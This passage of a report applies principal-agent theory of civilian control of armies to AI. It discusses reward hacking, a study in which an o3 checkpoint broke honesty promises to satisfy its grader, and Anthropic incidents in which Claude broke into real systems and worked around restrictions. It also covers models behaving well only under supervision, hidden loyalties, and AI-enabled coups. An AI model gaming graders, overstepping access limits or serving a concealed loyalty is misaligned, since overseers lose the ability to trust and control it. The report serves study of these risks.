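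Baker disagrees in *Agency Theory*, written with Africa's new democracies in mind. He argues that as long as a civilian government is more than a front for the army, civilians and soldiers each manoeuvre for advantage, and an observer can ask how the civilians monitor the army and how they can punish a disobedient officer. A government too weak to punish its own soldiers may get help from its neighbours. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. After soldiers seized power in Mauritania in 2005, the African Union withdrew the country's membership. The Union also has a peer review scheme that could monitor relations between governments and armies.

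Baker suggests milder penalties for lesser offences, such as expelling a country's officers from foreign military colleges or its units from regional standby forces. He also says that teaching a professional ethic to an army that once served a dictatorship takes many years, and that a new government can set up oversight much sooner.

He concedes that the African Union's action did not reverse the coup in Mauritania, and that the peer review scheme is voluntary and has little influence. He answers that such measures are possible in principle and deter more when governments invest more in them.

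Later events count against this argument. In 2008 General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had taken part in the Mauritanian coup of 2005, led another. After the army took power in Niger in 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS imposed sanctions and threatened to intervene, but it never sent troops, and Niger later left the bloc together with Mali and Burkina Faso, which were also under military rule. Outsiders can easily detect a successful coup, but they struggle to deter one because soldiers who capture a state gain a great deal, including the power to take it out of the organisation that is punishing them.

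Regional bodies are unlikely to discover ordinary shirking, such as a general in a member state inflating a troop estimate. Baker's remedy therefore applies mainly to coups, whereas Feaver designed his theory for disputes over policy. Neighbouring governments also have their own interests, and civilians who depend on them for punishment do not control them. Baker is right that monitoring and punishment are worth asking about in any country, but he has not shown that the theory can explain obedience where soldiers reject civilian authority.

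### What the public thinks of the right to be wrong

Most theorists of democratic civil-military relations accept that civilians have a right to be wrong. To find out whether Americans accept this too, Krebs and colleagues surveyed 1,921 people online in May and June 2019, using a sample that matched census figures for gender, age, education, race and region. They asked whose judgment should prevail when the president and his senior officers disagree, whereas earlier pollsters had usually asked whether people trusted the military.

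Nearly 40 per cent of respondents said that the president should approve a mission if senior officers approve of it, even if he thinks it is not worthwhile. Just over half said that he should reject a mission he favours if the officers object to it. A little over 45 per cent wanted him to follow the officers' advice on how to use forces on the battlefield when he disagrees with it. Asked whether senior officers should advocate publicly for the operations and policies they favour, 56.1 per cent agreed and 17.2 per cent disagreed.

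When officers objected to a mission, 58 per cent of Democrats wanted the president to give way, compared with 40.3 per cent of Republicans, although Republicans trusted the military more. Donald Trump was president at the time. Krebs and colleagues repeated a question from a 2013 survey, taken when Barack Obama was in office, to see whether the pattern had changed with the president. The table gives the share of each party who said the president should basically follow the generals' advice in wartime.

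| | 2013, under Obama | 2019, under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 9% | 28% |
| Republicans | 34% | 11% |

Many respondents apparently treated the generals as a check on a president they disliked, so the results are poor evidence that the public holds any settled theory of civilian control.

Even a stable majority in favor of letting generals decide on wars would not refute Feaver's principle, which concerns who may decide in a democracy and rests on elections. Those voters can elect a president who promises to follow the generals' advice, and he could still change his mind. The survey questions about missions also concern what a president should do, not whether officers may disobey him. A respondent could consistently want the president to defer to officers and want officers to obey him if he refuses.

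Public opinion matters to Feaver's explanation of why soldiers obey, because presidents hesitate to punish a popular military. The partisan results complicate this, because a president's own supporters may be quite willing to see him overrule or dismiss generals. If those are the voters he worries about, punishing the military may hurt him less politically than its general popularity suggests.

### Lawful orders that threaten democracy

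Feaver never asked soldiers to carry out illegal orders, and on Chalkboard Politics he stressed that officers train to refuse them. It is harder to say whether an officer may refuse an order that is lawful, or looks lawful, but endangers democracy. According to War on the Rocks, the historian Richard Kohn argues from civilian control that officers must obey even immoral orders unless they are clearly illegal. Milburn (2019), in *When Not to Obey Orders*, replied that an officer's oath, professional ethics and duty to subordinates may sometimes require him to disobey a legal order.

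The dispute grew sharper in May 2025, when Graham Parsons, a philosopher who resigned from West Point over restrictions on his scholarship, argued that a politically neutral military must sometimes disobey. Schake praised his resignation but rejected his conclusion. She wrote that almost nobody in the armed forces is qualified to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy, and that an army whose members each made that judgment would be insubordinate and ineffective. She called the idea praetorianism, after the Roman soldiers who became powerful enough to determine political outcomes. In her view, an officer who receives a lawful order can obey or resign. If the order is dangerous, she thinks courts and legislators should make it unlawful, and the military should do nothing while they argue.

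Parsons (2025), in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, answered his critics with an example from South Korea. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to seize the opposition-controlled National Assembly. According to prosecutors, he ordered them to break in and to open fire if necessary. The declaration did not meet the legal requirements, but ordinary soldiers could not have known that during the night, so their orders were not patently illegal. Some special forces soldiers retreated anyway, and a few bowed to the legislators in apology. Parsons thinks the soldiers were obliged to refuse, and that his critics' position implies the soldiers should have attacked.

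He limits the duty to passive refusal, and he wants those who refuse to submit willingly to punishment. In Feaver's terms, an officer who disobeys and then stands trial has shirked, but unlike the leader of a coup, she still accepts that civilians may punish her. Feaver thought democratic control depended on that acceptance.

Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, objects that Parsons gives no principle limiting when officers may refuse lawful orders. If they may refuse in the name of neutrality, Smith asks why generals should not also have refused to invade Iraq. He points to Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2006 and 2014, where armies intervened in the name of society or public order and the result was repression or military dominance. Parsons rules out coups like these, but Smith also fears that officers who grow used to seeing themselves as judges of the constitution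 may not stop at passive refusal.

Smith (2025) takes up the Korean example in a later article, *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity*, and recommends "structured dissent": officers should seek legal advice, ask for written clarification and take their concerns up the chain of command. Smith adds that soldiers sent into a legislature might meanwhile secure the area so that its members could still meet. This is sensible advice for most doubtful orders. In Seoul, however, the outcome depended on what happened within a few hours. A soldier ordered to stop legislators from meeting who instead protects their meeting is disobeying, so Smith and Parsons are closer on this hardest case than their language suggests.

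Within about three hours, the Korean legislators voted to end martial law. Schake could fairly call that vote the civilian remedy she prefers, but the legislators could hold it only because the soldiers had not cleared the building first.

Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong because voters can punish politicians for their mistakes. That reason does not apply to an order to close the legislature or seize the election commission, which attacks the means by which voters would do so. This justifies a narrow exception to the duty to obey. It would not have excused generals who refused to invade Iraq, since Americans could still vote on the war. Some borderline cases would remain uncertain. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told congressional investigators in 2021 that the military executes lawful orders, "and therein lie some judgment calls".

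Maurer wants Congress to pass a statute giving senior officers limited legal protection for defying certain orders to use force domestically. He compares a general to a company's lawyer, who under the American Bar Association's model rules represents the organisation and not its managers. If a manager is about to break the law in a way likely to seriously harm the company, the lawyer must act in the company's interest. On this view, a general owes his duty to the office of the president, not to the person who holds it. Feaver's simple game can't represent this distinction, because its principal is whichever civilian is giving the orders.

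## How principal-agent reasoning has been used for AI

Principal-agent writing on AI draws mainly on economics and law, and no published work on AI appears to apply Feaver's own model. The appeal of the economic version is clearest in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded a system with points, expecting it to race, and the system learned to score highly by spinning in circles around the targets without finishing the course. Much like an employer who tries to put every contingency into a contract, the designers had specified only something close to what they wanted.

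Human contracts have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. A mechanic who agrees to fix a car understands that he may not take parts from the car next to it, even if this isn't in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on law and custom as people do.

### The dispute over agency rents

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. AI systems would pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police, and these goals would gradually diverge from what people care about. Some systems would also seek influence, until humans lost control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that research on agency failures does not support this fear. He based his argument on agency rents, which are what an agent gains beyond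 its normal reward because the principal cannot monitor or replace it perfectly, such as a mechanic's profit on a gearbox that the car didn't need.

Hanson thought it plausible that rents grow in proportion to what agents do. If AI lets people do twice as much, they would then lose about twice as much to imperfect agents and still gain overall. Christiano's story, as Hanson read it, holds only if the losses grow faster than the gains. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results are noisy or when agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones.

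Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, answered with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals. Hanson's conclusion holds for AI only if institutions or rivals could also catch and punish powerful AI agents, which Armstrong thought nobody could count on.

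These cases show that agency can fail completely, but they don't show that clever advisers are the cause. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that establishing the cause would require knowing whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Hanson's evidence has a similar weakness, because a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents get smarter. Armstrong's argument about punishment is stronger, and Feaver also did not take punishment for granted.

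Carlier and Davidson took up the dispute in 2020, after consulting several economists, and concluded that the principal-agent literature transfers poorly to AI. Their first reason was that rents measure only part of the danger. Christiano told them that his scenario does not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones for years and later use the accumulated wealth and influence against people. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can extract, but not how it will use what it extracts.

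They also considered an older kind of story, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI system does something disastrous that its designers never thought of. Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude this danger and cannot be used as evidence that it is small. An economist could build a model with an unaware principal, but the harm would follow so directly from that assumption that the model would add little insight.

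Economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson ranked this as the most serious of the general difficulties, and after an extensive search they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A change in a model's assumptions can also change the best contract entirely, so a result about shareholders and managers may not hold for AI.

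They gave less weight to the objection that most models assume courts will enforce contracts. That assumption fails if AI becomes too powerful for any institution to punish, but it may hold while AI is about as capable as people. They also expected people to stop using AI agents that they could not hold to an agreement. They considered the objection that AI systems work without wages the least serious, because a model could replace the wage with another resource, such as computing power.

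Carlier and Davidson still thought new models might help estimate how large AI's rents would be. Copying an AI system is cheap, so competition could keep rents low, while complex tasks and weak monitoring would push them up. They had first written that agents would inevitably extract some rent, but softened this after a reader pointed to a model with imperfect monitoring and no rent. In a footnote they suggested that military security was a closer parallel than the firm, since guards have assassinated national leaders and protectors have killed kings. This parallel is close to Feaver's subject, though he mostly left violent betrayal aside.

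### Whether the usual remedies work on AI agents

Since then companies have begun selling AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Agency law, the rules for people who act on another's behalf, helps identify three questions to settle about such an instruction: what the agent may do without asking, what it must disclose and whether it may delegate part of the work to another agent. The common law generally lets human agents delegate only if the principal has consented, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal.

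Kolt finds agency law and economics useful for diagnosing problems, but he doubts that their usual remedies will work for AI. Employers motivate people with money, and he quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observed that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could build an agent that does care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver pointed out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. Incentives may also not help, since an AI agent often fails because it can't do an unfamiliar task.

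Monitoring is hard because AI agents can work faster than people can check and may act in ways that nobody predicted. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they are prone to the same faults. Kolt acknowledges that AI agents can keep detailed records of what they do, which in some ways makes them easier to monitor than human agents. Enforcement is also hard because fines and prison sentences have no obvious effect on software, and a business that depends on an agent may lose a lot by shutting it down. The threat of losing its freedom could deter an agent that valued it, but such an agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

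Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more hopeful in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They discuss systems in which one AI model divides a task among others and combines their answers. Each subordinate model has information that the supervisor lacks, and checking everything would remove most of the benefit of delegating. They cite experiments in which models deceived people when their goals conflicted, behaviour that AI researchers call scheming. They classify it as moral hazard when a model secretly works against its principal now, and as adverse selection when it behaves well to win trust that it plans to exploit later.

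They turn to mechanism design for remedies. This branch of economics studies which rules would lead self-interested people to a desired result. Their example is a gold miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. A find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a poor result $500, and hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds. The miner shirks on a fixed wage, so the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

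The bonus works because the miner wants money, and Kolt questions whether AI agents want anything that a principal could safely offer. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train AI models to optimise an objective, so treating them as maximisers may be more reasonable than treating people that way. But they don't specify what a contract with a model would be, and they leave the design of such contracts to future research. Mechanism design also includes rules that limit which outcomes are possible. These rules don't depend on the agent wanting a reward, and they look like the more promising half of the proposal.

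*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) separates conflicting goals from unequal information, which the miner example combines. In economics, conflicting goals don't always cause trouble, because an employer who could see everything could write a contract that made even a lazy miner work. Trouble can also arise without them, since a miner who shared the employer's goals could still do the wrong thing if the two of them knew different things. LaCroix thinks AI differs because it has no inherent values, so any conflict comes from people's failure to specify fully what they want. In his example, police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers already patrol. It therefore sends more police to the same neighbourhoods.

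LaCroix also asks whose goals count. The developer, the police department and the residents of a heavily patrolled district may want different things from the same system, so it can be aligned with one and misaligned with another. In Feaver's theory, elections identify the principal, although the president and Congress may still disagree. Nothing comparable identifies the principal of a commercial AI system. Kolt raises the same difficulty and leaves open whether an agent should serve its user, the company that built it or some wider public interest.

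### Feaver's theory and AI, part by part

None of these writers compares AI with Feaver's account of soldiers. The comparison that follows is this report's own, and it suggests only how far his terms might apply to AI.

Feaver treats the preference gap between civilians and officers as largely given. Officers already have their own views on policy, autonomy and honour, and a president can choose among officers but cannot change those views. An AI developer shapes the agent's preferences through training, which ought to make the gap easier to close, but training can also create a gap. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to produce what the grader scores highly even when the developers wanted something else, much as an officer might focus on what promotion boards reward and neglect the president's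 policy.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

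These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a finished product, but they show that as training went on, the model's conduct depended more on what the grader would reward. This complicates LaCroix's claim that people program an AI system's values. Nobody at OpenAI set out to make the model side with its grader against the company's leaders. The tendency came from a process the company had designed for another purpose.

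Shirking looks easier to detect in AI than in armies, because a developer can record everything an agent does. Unlike the Joint Chiefs, an AI model cannot withhold its logs, but someone still has to read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and the company did not discover a fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else as serious.

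Even with a full record, it may be unclear whether a model shirked. In those four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a faulty set-up. Much of Claude's conduct may therefore have come from misunderstanding its situation, which Feaver's model barely accounts for. Other cases fit his definition of shirking better. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and the company judged the real-world impact minimal. Even a hard-working model is shirking in Feaver's sense if it gets around a restriction to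 finish its assignment.

Punishment is the hardest part of Feaver's theory to apply to AI. In his game, the penalty for shirking changes what the officer and everyone watching expect shirking to lead to, but it does not change the officer's opinions. One general's dismissal could therefore influence others for decades. Training changes the agent itself and every copy the developer makes afterwards. If it removes the preference that led to the misconduct, the agent has nothing left to gain by shirking, so deterrence is unnecessary.

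However, Højmark and colleagues warn that training might not change a model's preferences and could merely update what it has learned about which behaviour earns reward in which setting. Training would then work much like a threat, discouraging misconduct wherever the model recognises supervision without changing its aims. The model would behave the same in either case while a grader is present, but its behaviour may differ greatly without one. A president can tolerate the same uncertainty about his officers' motives as long as the threat of punishment remains credible, but a developer who plans to leave an AI agent unsupervised needs to know whether training has changed its preferences.

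Some of what developers do resembles Feaver's other tools more than punishment. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded to its October findings by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. Civilians do something similar when they take a task back from the military. This removes the opportunity to shirk, so it would work even on an agent that penalties could not influence. However, the principal also loses whatever the agent could have done with the access.

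The remaining problem is selection. Developers who test a model before release face the same difficulty as civilians choosing officers. A model that follows the grader may score well on alignment tests because they are graded, so developers cannot use a high score to distinguish it from a model that shares their aims. The o3 result loosely resembles Feaver's suspicion that good fighters make difficult subordinates, since the training that improved the model's abilities also made it more responsive to the grader. But developers, unlike presidents, can copy the candidate, give the copies opposite beliefs about what brings reward, and see whether they behave differently.

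### The danger of an agent that always obeys

All of these writers worry about agents that fail their principals, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises the possibility of AI serving one principal too faithfully. Anyone who wants to stage a coup today must persuade soldiers to take part, and soldiers' reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. A leader who commanded autonomous weapons and robots instead of soldiers would not need to persuade anyone. Only part of the army would have to be automated, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

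Such an army could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under threat of war hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. In another case, the developer builds in a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, and the army fails to detect it in testing. That would be an extreme form of adverse selection, because the supplier would know about a loyalty that the buyer cannot see.

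The scenarios assume AI that surpasses human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and armies willing to hand it weapons on a large scale, but the point about obedience does not depend on these details. A robot army that carried out a president's order to close the legislature would be working perfectly by the functional half of Feaver's definition. Feaver could leave this danger out of his theory because human soldiers always kept some ability to refuse, as the special forces in Seoul did.

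Forethought therefore wants military AI to judge some orders for itself and sometimes refuse them, even when a leader insists that they are legal. This extends the dispute over whether officers may refuse lawful orders to AI, where it is harder to settle. Designers would have to decide in advance how a system should act when authorities disagree about the law or when it lacks the facts to judge. A leader might also use AI to write a justification that the system would accept. A system able to refuse a bad order could also wrongly refuse a good one, which would violate Feaver's principle of civilian control.

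Some of Forethought's other proposals depend less on the AI's judgment. Governments could buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Rivalry between the armed services already helps presidents control them, and dividing military AI in this way would also protect the public from the president.
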